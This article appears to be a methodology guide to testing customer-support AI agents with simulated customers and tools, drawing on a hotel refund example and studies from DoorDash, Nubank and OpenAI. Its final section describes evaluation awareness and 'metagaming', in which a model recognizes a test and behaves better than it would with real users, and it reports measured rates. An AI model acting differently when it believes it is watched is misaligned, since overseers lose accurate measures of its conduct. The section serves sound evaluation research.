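When a guest's manner is described with adjectives such as "angry" or "distraught", the same scenario can be a different test depending on which model plays the guest. Zhu and colleagues told simulated customers in τ-bench that they were "extremely distraught". Llama 3-70b wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote only that it was really upset. GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with the benchmark's behavioral instructions and 514 without them.

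Removing those instructions raised the agent's average success on the shop tasks from 61.4% to 68.4% across six simulator models. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the instructions add artificial difficulty. Exaggeration can't be the whole explanation, though, because the largest gain, from 60.5% to 77.2%, came with GPT-4o as the simulator, and it hardly exaggerated. Some of the instructions probably made the tasks harder in legitimate ways, for example by having the customer insist on something.

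The models wrote polished, cooperative prose when given no description of the user's manner. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that simulated users create an "easy mode" that inflates agents' success rates.

Zhu and colleagues instead derive each customer's manner from a real user's messages. They had GPT-4o read the conversations of about 7,300 people in WildChat and write up to 15 commands for each person, with quoted examples. One command is to use "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation, with the example "hmm i think the older people". The examples show how strong each habit should be. They also keep the task and the manner in separate blocks of the prompt, so a team can change each independently.

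The hotel could write three or four such commands from the original transcript. It should invent or alter the examples, because the guest's exact words may identify her.

Giving a simulated customer a realistic manner can keep it from following the scenario. In one airline scenario, the customer was supposed to have two named reservations canceled and the others left alone. A simulated customer with a terse style wrote only "proceed with cancelling the reservations as listed", and the agent canceled four. In another, the customer was supposed to ask for a refund five times and then give up without canceling, but a simulated customer with a hesitant persona agreed to cancel at the first attempt. Both runs count as failures of the agent, although the simulated customer had departed from the scenario. Real customers leave things out too, so the first case might still interest a developer, but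 it no longer tests what its author intended.

The hotel should therefore check what the simulated guest did before grading the candidate. *EVA-Bench* runs automatic validation checks on every conversation before computing any scores. Checking only the failed conversations and throwing out those with a faulty guest would inflate the pass rate, because passes in which the guest had given away the booking date would still count.

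### Variants that change one fact

A single scenario can't distinguish a candidate that reads dates correctly from one that refuses every refund. The team can make variants by changing one fact at a time:

| What changes | Correct answer | An agent that puts the month first | An agent that always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No refund | Promises a refund (wrong) | Right |
| Booking date is "05/02/2026" | Refund | Reads 2 May and refuses (wrong) | Wrong |
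| She writes on 28 July, eleven days ahead | Refund | Right, for the wrong reason | Wrong |
| Tool returns "2 May 2026" | No refund | Right | Right |

The second row tests for the reverse of the original failure, wrongly refusing a guest a refund. The hotel may never have noticed this fault, because wrongful refusals don't appear among the forbidden promises. If a candidate fails the first row but passes the fourth, the date format is almost certainly the cause.

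Jiang and colleagues choose scenarios on this principle at Keeta. They measure coverage in decision branches, the points where a fact or an action changes the correct decision. Fifty rewordings of the guest's request would all belong to the same branch, so they wouldn't test more of the policy. They are still useful for checking whether a candidate's answer depends on how a guest writes.

Each version of the agent has to face the same conditions, or the team won't know whether a difference in results comes from the agent. Jiang and colleagues keep the simulated user, the rules for how actions change the records, the tools, the maximum run length, and the judging procedure the same. If the hotel switches to a newer model for its simulated guest, it should rerun the current agent with that guest.

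### Leaving out the old agent's path

A common mistake is to write the scenario as a summary of the transcript. A language model might summarize the refund dispute from the guest's point of view as "Guest asks to cancel, learns that she will get a full refund, and asks when the money will arrive." A simulated guest given this summary could open by claiming that the hotel has already promised her a refund. The scenario would then test how the candidate handles a disputed promise, which is worth testing but is a different situation from the original.

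The story should stop just before the guest's first message. The scenario should include what she did in response to the incumbent agent only as a conditional, such as "if the agent promises money, she asks when it will arrive."

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds such conditions into a simulator for coding agents. The simulator tracks the real user's intents from a recorded session. An intent opens when its conditions are met, and the simulator drops it after several turns without progress. The run ends when no intents are left or when none has changed for several turns. In the hotel case, "cancel the stay" would be open from the start, "ask for an exception" would open after a refusal, and "ask when the money will arrive" would never open if the candidate promised nothing.

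The old agent's actions can also influence the pass criterion. In *SWE-WhatIf*, a language model writes a list of goals for each task from the recorded session alone, and another checks the final state against the list. This is reasonable when the session shows what the user wanted. But the hotel's recorded conversation ends with a promised refund, so a model that saw only the transcript might list "guest receives €480" as a goal. The candidate would then fail for giving the right answer. The team should base the criterion on the terms and the reviewer's verdict.

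*SWE-WhatIf* does use one fact about the old conversation, which is its length. It multiplies the share of goals met, $s$, by a factor for the user's effort:

$$s \times \frac{n_{\text{real}}+1}{n_{\text{sim}}+1},$$

where $n_{\text{real}}$ and $n_{\text{sim}}$ are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after their opening request. If the real guest sent three more messages and the simulated one needed seven, a candidate that met every goal would score 0.5. For the refund scenario this would be a poor measure, because a false promise satisfies a guest quickly and an honest refusal takes longer. The hotel could use it to compare two candidates that both pass.

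### DoorDash's platform for support chatbots

DoorDash used to test changes to its support chatbot by giving them to a small share of users, often 1%, and reading the transcripts. Two posts by its engineers describe the system it now uses before that step: *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) and *Inside DoorDash's one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots* (Gong and Bamba, 2026).

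The system makes one scenario from each production transcript it uses, so engineers can trace every simulated conversation to a real case. It first groups transcripts by type of issue and retrieves the related data, such as the order, the delivery address, the drop-off instructions and the messages between customer and driver. A language model then extracts the customer's story, characteristics and behavior, the type of issue, any signs that the customer wanted a human, and how the case was resolved.

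The simulated customer starts with an opening based on production conversations. After each reply from the chatbot, it considers whether the reply addressed the issue, whether the conversation is making progress or repeating itself, and whether the chatbot needs more information. It then decides whether to answer, clarify, push back or ask for a person. It is usually instructed to give the chatbot several chances before asking for a person. It can also upload a picture if the chatbot requests it.

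Meanwhile, a mock server answers the chatbot's tool calls. Each simulated conversation has a marker in its request headers, and the software around the chatbot sends marked requests to the mock server instead of the live systems. The server has three ways of answering:

- It returns a fixed answer for a tool, for example that the account is under suspicion of fraud.
- It takes real data from the original case and changes selected fields, such as the order's status.
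- For refunds and credits, it applies configurable rules in place of the live service, including rules for fraud and expensive orders.

When the system mixes old and current data, it shifts the timestamps so that the intervals between events stay the same. This works for a late delivery, where only the length of the delay matters. Shifting the dates would spoil the hotel's scenario, even if done to de-identify the transcript, so the hotel should keep the original dates and set the test environment's clock to 6 August.

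Graders mark each finished conversation pass or fail on questions chosen for that chatbot feature. By January, DoorDash had more than 50 of these graders. In one published example, a simulated customer reported that three cookies and some pulled pork were missing and eventually accepted a $55 refund. The chatbot passed for escalation, identifying the issue, showing empathy and not inventing facts. It failed for not following policy and for being verbose, repetitive and robotic, four failures that a single pass mark for "issue resolved" would have hidden.

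The example also shows the polish that Zhu and colleagues describe. The scenario describes the customer as "polite, detail-oriented, frustrated" and quotes the real customer as writing "it said it was under review idk why". The simulated customer asks the same thing in complete, well-punctuated sentences.

DoorDash also has a scripted mode, in which the simulated customer follows a set sequence. In the published script, the customer asks for a person, the chatbot offers to help first, and the customer gives in and reports that an order never came. This is useful for testing that flow, but it depends on the chatbot responding as scripted. If a new version transferred the customer to a person immediately, the rest of the script would no longer apply.

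That scripted test found a failure that a one-reply replay would have missed. The customer asked for an $18 refund to the original payment method. The chatbot applied $18 in DoorDash credits instead, admitted the mistake when the customer objected, and said it couldn't reverse it. The published transcript names the tool the chatbot called but not the arguments or the result, so readers can't tell whether the chatbot chose the wrong option or the mock server returned the wrong one. Anyone investigating a simulated failure needs to see both the arguments and the result.

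DoorDash makes several claims about the system's effects, and no outside party has confirmed them in these posts:

| Claim | What qualifies it |
|---|---|
| For questions about order status, 46% of 302 simulated conversations escalated to a person, compared with 44% of 175 live ones | With samples this small, the true simulated rate could be about 7 points below the live one or 11 points above it |
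| Hallucinations fell by 90% in simulation | Warne and colleagues say this carried over to production but give no live figures |
| More than 200 simulated conversations take under five minutes, and a round of changes takes hours instead of days | This measures speed, not accuracy |
| Improvements found in simulation hold up in live traffic | The posts describe follow-up monitoring without reporting its results |

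The escalation figures are encouraging but don't fully support Gong and Bamba's claim that the simulated conversations are representative. The simulated rate depends partly on the instructions about when a customer should give up, so it can match the live rate even if simulated and real customers escalate for different reasons. The comparison also covers only one feature.

Reviewers had noticed hallucinations in which the chatbot misread fields and suggested policies that didn't exist. The engineers suspected that it was receiving too much raw data. They wrote a grader for invented facts, made scenarios from the failed cases, and ran the existing chatbot on them for a baseline. Then they added a layer that condenses the tool results into a structured summary and tried dozens of versions of it. Some left out details the chatbot needed, and others were still too cluttered.

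Running the old chatbot on the same scenarios made the comparison fair. But after dozens of attempts on one set of scenarios, part of the 90% may come from fitting the summary to those cases. DoorDash runs its full set of graders before release and then an A/B test, which is a sensible precaution against this.

### How Snowglobe builds customers for Nubank

DoorDash's scenarios can only cover situations that customers have already been in. Nubank uses a simulator called Snowglobe, developed by Guardrails AI, which can start without any transcripts. It needs only a description of the agent and the definitions of the agent's tools. From these, a group of language-model agents works out what people would use the agent for, what kinds of customers it has and what data they would have, how the tools depend on each other, and what events would lead a customer to need each tool.

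For a card-delivery agent with tools for tracking a card and changing an address, Snowglobe might infer a case where a customer moved last month and their card went to the old flat, even if nobody at the bank has seen that happen.

A team can also give Snowglobe a prompt that restricts a run to certain uses or behaviors, and a set of past conversations. Snowglobe extracts from these conversations the uses, the customers' ways of writing, and how common each is. Nubank supplied both kinds of knowledge about its agent and used real conversations that it had set aside for this purpose.

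A run then goes as follows:

1. An orchestrator divides the planned conversations among combinations of use and style, so that rare combinations get their share.
2. For each combination, it creates personas. Each has a style, some personal data, topics to raise and a plan for how the situation will develop.
3. Each persona holds one or more conversations with the agent and responds to what the agent writes.
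4. A conversation ends when the persona reaches its goal, when the goal looks unreachable, or at a limit on its length.

When a Snowglobe persona exposes a failure, a team can't check an original customer's record to see whether the situation is realistic, as it could with DoorDash's method. The orchestrator also chooses the mix of scenarios, so the share of conversations that fail doesn't estimate how common failures are in production unless the mix matches production traffic. Alcobaça and colleagues advise teams to record the mix and to keep runs that imitate normal traffic separate from runs that probe a particular weakness.

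For the hotel, scenarios from confirmed failures make better regression tests. Generated customers are better for exploring a new feature, such as a tool for booking airport transfers, because the hotel has no transcripts about it yet.

Alcobaça and colleagues found that a batch of 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes on average. Most of the engineering effort went into connecting the agent, and the tool definitions, examples, login arrangements and simulator profiles needed continual updating. Screening also caught some technical faults. In one case, the model server lacked the component that turns the model's output into tool calls, which customers would have noticed within minutes of a release.

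### Reusing real messages while they still fit

An invented customer always differs somewhat from a real one, so it makes sense to keep the real customer's words for as long as possible. Herrera and colleagues (ICLR 2026) did this with a hybrid simulator in MAMuT, their method for improving the prompts of several cooperating agents. In their grocery assistant, one agent coordinates others that handle tasks such as searching for products and filling the cart.

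At each turn, the simulator compares the new system's action with the one in the log. It does this with natural language inference, a test of whether one statement follows from another. If the two actions mean the same thing, the simulator sends the customer's real next message. If they differ, a persona model writes a reply that fits the original customer's constraints, such as a budget or a diet.

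In the hotel's case, the incumbent might have asked, "What's your booking number?" and the candidate, "Could you send me your booking reference?" The real guest's answer fits both questions. When the incumbent then promises a refund and the candidate refuses one, the persona starts writing the guest's replies. By then it has some of her real messages to imitate.

If the comparison wrongly treats equivalent replies as different, the test replaces a real message with an invented one that still makes sense. Wrongly treating different replies as equivalent is worse, because the guest then gives an answer that doesn't fit. Suppose the incumbent promised €480 and a candidate promises €430. A loose comparison might miss the difference, and the guest's "Great" would make it look as though she had accepted the smaller sum. The hotel should make the comparison strict for anything that involves money,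 dates or a refusal.

MAMuT uses the simulator to search for better prompts. It takes logged conversations, finds failures, proposes changes to all the agents' prompts together, and reruns the conversations. It keeps a change only if scores improve on held-out cases and safety does not get worse. On 238 held-out conversations, this raised the overall pass rate to 84.7%, compared with 77.1% when each agent's prompt was improved separately. The safety score rose from 76% to 88%.

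These figures support improving the prompts together. Herrera and colleagues didn't compare the hybrid simulator with a persona that writes every message, so the figures don't show that the hybrid is better. They report checking the persona with a Turing test and ratings of whether it kept to the customer's intent, but don't give the results.

### Tools that are safe and consistent

Even when the guest is simulated, a real booking system can pay out real money. If the candidate fails the refund scenario on live tools, it may send €480 to someone or cancel a real stay, and the team will want to run the scenario many times. Williams and colleagues note that the harms a test is meant to forecast could happen during the test. Jiang and colleagues add that running tests on production systems involves sensitive data.

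The simplest replacement is a list of fixed answers, where every call to the booking lookup returns the same text. This fails as soon as the candidate changes something. After it cancels the stay, the lookup would still show an active booking, so the candidate might reasonably try again or tell the guest that the cancellation didn't work. A reviewer would then blame the candidate for a contradiction in the test.

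The tools' answers have to agree with each other throughout a conversation. A record shouldn't change between two lookups if nothing has happened in between, and it should change after an action that alters it. There are several ways to achieve this:

| Kind of simulated tool | Where it works well | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers | One lookup whose result never changes | Any action that changes a record |
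| Small test database | A few well-understood tools, as at the hotel | Outside services that the team can't rebuild |
| Language model | Tools with too many possible calls to prepare for | It may contradict itself or tidy up awkward data |

Snowglobe uses language models and keeps no database. It first learns how the tools relate to one another. During a conversation, the persona that plays the customer also answers the agent's tool calls, using these relationships and its own partial data. Each conversation is therefore self-contained, and what the customer says will tend to match the records. This can also be a weakness, because guests are sometimes wrong about their own bookings, and if the records always agree with the customer, the agent never has to handle that mistake.

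For the refund scenario, a small test database is better than a language model imitating the booking lookup, because the model might well rewrite the date as "2 May 2026" and hide the fault.

### OpenAI's four aids to a tool simulator

A hotel agent may have five tools, but a coding agent can run almost any command and may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the tools when they replayed the Codex traffic of OpenAI's own employees. They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

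- **The original run.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, and for a similar call it can work out a plausible one. It can also reproduce temporary faults, such as a lost connection. Williams and colleagues consider these important because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. This aid becomes less useful the further the new model departs from the old one's path.
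- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator has a copy of the project in an isolated container, including files that the programmer hadn't yet saved to the project's history. It can run commands there and return the real output, as long as they don't need a network or other outside systems.
- **A database of past tool calls and their results.** These come from other conversations and show the simulator what a given tool's answers normally look like.
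- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned, without being able to change anything.

The hotel has an equivalent for each: the incumbent's original lookup, a snapshot of the booking records and terms, real tool answers without guests' details, and read-only access to information such as room descriptions. The read-only access should cover only information that rarely changes, because a live lookup returns today's data.

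Williams and colleagues showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 two endings of the same task, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of pairs without the aids and in 49.5% with all four, where 50% is chance. Each aid they tested helped by itself, and the benefits appeared to add up.

This is good evidence that the aids make simulated results more plausible, though the last figure depends on the judge. The simulator and the judge were both based on GPT-5.4, and a model may overlook the kinds of error that it makes itself. Williams and colleagues revised the instructions of both over eight rounds, improving the simulator and then the judge, so the judge is less likely to be easily fooled. The agent was GPT-5.4 in the real ending and GPT-5.5 in the simulated one, so the judge may sometimes have chosen based on the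 agents' style rather than the tools' answers.

A plausible answer can also be wrong. If the simulated lookup returned "04/05/2026" instead of "02/05/2026", no judge would have reason to doubt it.

### What simulated tools leave untested

Nubank's simulation replaces every tool that can change something, though tools that only read, such as a search of help articles, may stay live. Alcobaça and colleagues note that it therefore doesn't test whether the bank's own systems work, how long they take to respond, what data they keep from one conversation to the next, or what else an action triggers.

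The simulated tools can also fall behind the real ones. Suppose the hotel's booking supplier starts returning dates with the month first. The test database still puts the day first, so a candidate that reads dates as day-first passes every scenario and then misreads real bookings. The hotel can catch this by sending a few harmless lookups to the live tool each night and checking whether the answers have the same format as the simulated ones.

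Test traffic could also reach the live system. DoorDash relies on a marker to direct simulated requests to its mock server. If a new tool ignored the marker, a simulated customer could receive a real refund. The hotel should run its tests on machines that can't connect to the live payment system, so that the same mistake would produce only an error.

Some failures depend on both the agent and the real system. For example, the live refund service might pay a guest but time out before confirming the payment, and the agent might then order the refund again. The hotel can simulate the timeout to see whether the candidate retries, but an engineer has to test the refund service itself to learn whether it would pay the guest twice.

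## Judging whether a simulation resembles production

The hotel team now has a simulated guest, a test database and a set of scenarios, and the candidate makes a forbidden promise in 5% of the simulated refund conversations. How useful that figure is depends on the simulation's fidelity, meaning how closely it matches production in the respects that matter for the decision. People use the word to mean that simulated conversations look like real ones, that the agent fails equally often in simulation and production, or that several versions of the agent rank in the same order in both.

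### Looks, rates and order

Each of these can hold without the other two. Suppose the hotel has already used three versions of its agent in production and now runs all three in three different simulations. The figures show how many refund conversations contain a forbidden promise:

| Setting | Version A | Version B | Version C | What matches production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 3.6% | 3.3% | 3.0% | |
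| Lifelike guests, clear dates | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% | Looks |
| Stilted guests, usual mix of cases | 3.1% | 3.3% | 3.5% | Rates, roughly |
| Stilted guests, only ambiguous dates | 60% | 50% | 40% | Order |

In the simulation with clear dates, nobody could tell the transcripts from real ones, but the test database writes dates as "2 May 2026", which removes the cause of most failures. In the simulation with the usual mix of cases, the guests write as formally as lawyers and every failure rate is within half a percentage point of the true one, but the versions rank in reverse order. This can happen because successive versions often differ by less than the simulation's error. In the last simulation, every scenario contains the ambiguous date, so the failure rates are far too high, but the best version still ranks first.

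To choose between a candidate and the incumbent, or among a dozen prompts, the hotel mainly needs a simulation that ranks them correctly. Alcobaça and colleagues use simulation at Nubank for such comparisons and argue that it therefore doesn't have to reproduce production metrics exactly. The hotel needs accurate rates if it will release only versions that would mislead fewer than 100 guests a week. Simulated transcripts need to look like real ones when reviewers read them to find failures they haven't seen before, or when the agent might behave differently because it recognizes a test.

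### Nubank's four diagnostics

Alcobaça and colleagues checked their simulator, Snowglobe, against four successive versions of Nubank's card-delivery agent. For each version, they compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones that they had not used to configure the simulator. They also ran a simpler simulator of their own, in which one language model played the customer and another answered the tool calls.

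The first comparison was of length, and the simulated customers wrote far too much:

| | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Median words written by the customer | 19 | 111 |
| Conversations with at most 50 customer words | 89.0% | 22.4% |
| Conversations with at least 200 customer words | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Median number of customer messages | 3 | 6 |
| Conversations with at most two customer messages | 36.8% | 16.4% |

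A quarter of the simulated conversations reached the limit of eight customer messages. If an agent tends to guess when a customer types three words and leaves, this simulation would rarely trigger that behavior.

To compare content, Alcobaça and colleagues converted each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. They averaged the embeddings in each group and measured the distance between the averages. The smallest distance between real and simulated conversations was 0.035, where 0 means the averages point in the same direction. For every version, the simulated group was closer to the real one than either was to a set of real conversations about other subjects.

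That standard is easy to meet, because it mostly confirms that the simulated conversations are about card delivery. The simpler simulator also met it, and was closer to production than Snowglobe for one of the four versions. An average hides differences between individual conversations, and this one evidently wasn't much affected by simulated customers writing six times too many words.

Seven people who knew the business then read 50 real and 50 simulated conversations with the newest version, without the tool calls, and labeled each as real or simulated. They labeled 42 of the real ones and 35 of the simulated ones correctly, or 77% overall, compared with 50% for guessing. A rule that called a conversation real if the customer wrote at most 50 words would have been right about 83% of the time across the four versions. Length may therefore explain much of what the experts noticed, and Nubank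 could probably fix a difference in length more easily than a subtler one.

### Four versions are too few to test a ranking

The diagnostic closest to Nubank's purpose compares grader scores. Five graders marked each conversation for faults such as mishandling a card reissue, failing to check the delivery data, or being long-winded. The figures are average failure rates over the five, so lower is better:

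| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.408 | 0.437 | 0.363 | 0.297 |
| Snowglobe | 0.331 | 0.556 | 0.338 | 0.303 |
| Simpler simulator | 0.453 | 0.432 | 0.379 | 0.457 |

Both simulators miss the production rates by about 0.057 on average, but Snowglobe correctly identifies the best version (4) and the worst (2), while the simpler simulator ranks version 4 last. A team that compared the simulators only by average error would miss that Snowglobe ranks the versions better.

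Alcobaça and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.74 between Snowglobe's scores and production, and a Kendall's tau of 0.67. Tau looks at every pair of versions and counts how many the simulation puts in the right order ($C$) and how many in the wrong order ($D$):

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D} = \frac{5 - 1}{6} \approx 0.67.$$

Of the six pairs among the four versions, Snowglobe ranked only versions 1 and 3 in the wrong order. Its scores for those two differ by 0.007, well within the sampling error, so the scores don't really separate them.

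With only four versions, a tau of 0.67 is weak evidence of agreement with production. Four versions can be ordered in 24 ways. One order matches production exactly and three others differ by a single swap of neighbors, so a random order would reach a tau of at least 0.67 one time in six. A Pearson correlation of 0.74 or more is also weak evidence with four points, because it would occur about 13% of the time if the scores were unrelated and normally distributed.

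Alcobaça and colleagues also repeatedly resampled the conversations, and version 4 ranked best in 97% of Snowglobe's samples and version 2 worst in all of them. This shows that they simulated enough conversations to be confident about which versions Snowglobe ranks best and worst. It can't show that Snowglobe would rank a fifth version correctly, because resampling conversations doesn't add versions.

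A simulation can get the direction of a change right but its size badly wrong. From version 1 to version 2, the failure score rose by 0.029 in production and by 0.225 in the Snowglobe simulation, almost eight times as much. A team that used the simulated figure to decide how urgently to withdraw version 2 would have overreacted.

Two of the paper's sixteen authors work at Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe. They and their coauthors published several unflattering results, including the lengths and the experts' success, but they also designed the simpler simulator that Snowglobe beat. A replication by people with no stake in the product would be more useful than another diagnostic on the same four versions.

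The hotel could run a stronger test of its simulator by running old versions of its agent in it, if it kept their prompts and tools. With six versions, a tau of 0.67 or more would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The old versions should differ about as much as a typical candidate differs from the incumbent, since almost any simulator can rank a good agent above a terrible one.

### What happens when people replace the simulator

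Two studies from 2026 replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with people and left the agent unchanged. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* had 451 people attempt 165 retail and airline tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer, and reached 77.8% with the most favorable ones.

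The differences in behavior help explain this. The table compares people with GPT-4o, a frequently used simulator:

| Share of the customer's messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite wording | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Switches to another approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number at the start, while a real customer might give only a first name. When something went wrong, the simulated customers usually suggested another way forward instead of complaining. Testing with such customers will make an agent that can't cope with missing information look better than it is.

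The bias can also work against the agent. A patient guest who keeps asking gives the agent more chances to make a forbidden promise. If real guests usually leave after three messages and simulated ones stay for eight, a failure that tends to come late will be more common in the simulation. Guests who are too clear and cooperative would hide the hotel's failures, but their extra patience could add to them, so the overall failure rate might match production by accident.

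The other study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), gave 18 shop tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The tasks were spread evenly across six levels of difficulty, from those the agent had failed in all five trial runs with a simulated customer to those it had completed in all five. The agent's average success rate with the simulated customer was therefore 50% by design. With American speakers of Standard English it was 50.6%, but within each difficulty level the two rates differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points.

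Part of that gap comes from choosing tasks by their past results. As with saved failures, some of the "impossible" tasks had failed only by chance, and success on them would have risen in any second round, whether the users were human or simulated. Task selection is a harder way to explain the difference in what caused the failures. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and blamed the agent in 48.9% of the simulated ones and 24.5% of the human ones. People caused 62.2% of the human failures, for example by misunderstanding something or completing only part of the task. An engineer who worked from the simulated failures would focus on the agent's execution and overlook how it handles confused customers.

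The simulation also represented some customers better than others. The agent completed 39.4% of tasks for speakers of African American Vernacular English, 11 points fewer than for speakers of Standard English. The average gap between simulated and human results was also wider for the first group, at 20.3 points compared with 11.7. A hotel that tested with only one simulated guest would see neither difference. Results also depended on which model played the customer. On the full set of shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5, a larger difference than many releases make to an agent's success rate.

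The participants in both studies were playing a role from written instructions, which they could misread, and had no money of their own at stake. Real customers act on their own wishes, so some of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues attribute to people may be rarer in production. Logs of real customers, like those Nubank used, are a better standard where a company has them.

People also judged success differently from the benchmark. In the 451-person study, participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had failed to be successes, and a third of those it had passed to be failures or only partial successes. A participant may not know the shop's policy, and a hotel guest would likewise call a forbidden refund a success. But even a simulator that imitates customers perfectly can give the hotel misleading results if its pass criterion leaves out what guests care about.

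### Simulated users who lose track of their goal

A simulated user can sound natural but stop pursuing the goal in its scenario. In *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a customer who should hold out for a refund but accepts store credit. They split each goal into parts, such as a task, a preference or a rule of behavior, and had a model check after every turn whether the simulated user had kept to each one. When open models with up to 72 billion parameters played the user, they failed on 10 to 40% of the parts.

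They also read about 50 conversations by two small models and classified the lapses. A third were confusions, such as returning an item that the user should have exchanged. Another 23% contradicted the user's instructions, 21% came from ending too early or never ending, 12% from running out of turns, and 11% from focusing on only one part of the goal. Reminding the simulated user of its progress before each message raised the success rate by up to 5.4 percentage points, and further training raised it by up to 14.1. Larger and newer models probably drift less, but the hotel can't assume that they don't drift at all.

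Drift by the simulated guest can lower both versions' pass rates without changing which version scores higher. Suppose that the incumbent would pass 60% of the hotel's scenarios and the candidate 80%, but the guest abandons her goal in a fifth of the runs, each of which counts as a failure. The scores fall to 48% and 64%, which understate both versions but still put the candidate ahead. If the candidate is more persuasive, however, and the guest abandons her goal in 40% of its runs, it also scores 48% and loses its lead. The team should therefore report how often the guest drifted with each version, and distrust the comparison if the two figures differ much.

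### Correcting simulated users with logs

The obvious remedy is to make simulated users imitate real ones. Zhu and colleagues wrote style instructions for simulated users from real people's chats, then had GPT-4o compare each simulated conversation with the original on five points. The overall share of matches rose from 24.2% without the instructions to 45.3% with them.

Those averages include the user's technical knowledge, which matched 93% of the time in both conditions. Without it, the average match rate rose from about 7% to 33%, a larger improvement from a much lower starting point than in the overall averages. Writing style was the hardest to copy, matching 26.2% of the time even with the instructions, because GPT-4o kept tidying up its prose. The 45.3% average is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the judge would match two real conversations by the same person.

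Making the simulated customer's style more realistic changed the agent's results on τ-bench, but not consistently. Averaged over six models that played the customer, the agent's success fell by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 points on retail tasks. For individual models, the effect ranged from a gain of 7.3 points to a loss of 15.5. The model with the largest loss was ignoring its system instructions altogether, so a lower score doesn't prove that a simulated user has become more lifelike.

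The same caution applies to models trained specifically to act as users. *Flipping the Dialogue* reports that better assistants make worse simulated users, and that GPT-4o's score on coding and math conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when a purpose-built user model replaced an assistant in the user's role. But the 451-person study tested four specialized models as customers, and the agent succeeded less often with each of them than with humans. The study attributes this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, and reports that one of them sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

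The best evidence on whether user profiles help simulations rank different agents comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025). It collected 909 conversations in which people got help with math problems or with writing a document. People rated nine assistants, and a grader rated the same assistants after they talked with simulated users. Across 27 combinations of assistant and type of task, adding a profile of each user raised the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for math and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. In the math conversations, the profiles also cut the simulated users' average message from about 90 words to 24. People averaged 16.

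Copying people's writing style alone barely improved the ratings. In math tutoring, copying how people interacted helped most, such as how much they answered at once and whether they asked for clarification. For the hotel, this suggests working on when the guest reveals her booking number and how she reacts to a refusal before working on her spelling.

These correlations are probably higher than a company would get with its own candidates. Dou and colleagues took each simulated user's profile from the same conversation that the simulated user then re-created. Their nine assistants also ranged from leading models of the time to small ones that people rated clearly lower, whereas a company's candidate may differ from the incumbent by only one paragraph of instructions.

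Fixing one bias can make others worse. The 451-person study rewrote a simulated customer's instructions based on its findings and tried them on 50 tasks. Some of the simulated customer's habits became more like people's, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the average gap between simulated and human success rates widened from 18 to 29 points. The study recommends using one set of human conversations to improve the simulator and another to test it. It also recommends having people repeat a small part of the comparison to check whether the agents still rank in the same order.

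Google Research's *ConvApparel* proposes a way to check whether a simulated user reacts realistically to an unfamiliar agent. Researchers train the simulated user only on conversations with a good agent, then connect it to a deliberately bad one. If it has learned how people behave, its frustration should rise about as much as real people's did. A company faces the same problem whenever it tests a candidate agent with a simulated user built from the current agent's logs. The hotel could build its simulated guest from last month's transcripts, run it against an old version that annoyed people, and compare how many simulated and real guests asked for a human.

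### Whether the agent can tell that it is a test

A simulation also has to seem real to the agent. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with customers, even if its reasoning never mentions the test. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can distort the ranking of models as well as their measured failure rates. Suppose the incumbent and the candidate both fail in 4% of conversations they take to be real and 1% of those they take to be tests. If the incumbent recognizes a fifth of the hotel's scenarios as tests and the candidate recognizes four-fifths, their measured failure rates will be 3.4% and 1.6%. The candidate will seem about twice as good, although both would fail equally often with real guests.

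Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2 throughout. They gave a separate copy of the model a full transcript and asked whether it came from real use or an evaluation. They also searched the original model's chain of thought for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how overseers would check or score its work.

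| Source of the transcripts | Judged an evaluation when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replays of such conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
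| AIME (competition math) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Two private OpenAI tests, one of coding and one of question answering, scored about 99% on the first measure. The detector misjudged 5% of real conversations, largely those in which people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork, so a realistic simulation should aim to match the rate in real traffic rather than zero.

This is good evidence that replaying ChatGPT conversations doesn't reveal to the model that it is being tested. The result is roughly what one would expect, because a replay differs from the real conversation only in its last reply. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, so the result doesn't show whether a candidate model would notice that another model had written the earlier replies.

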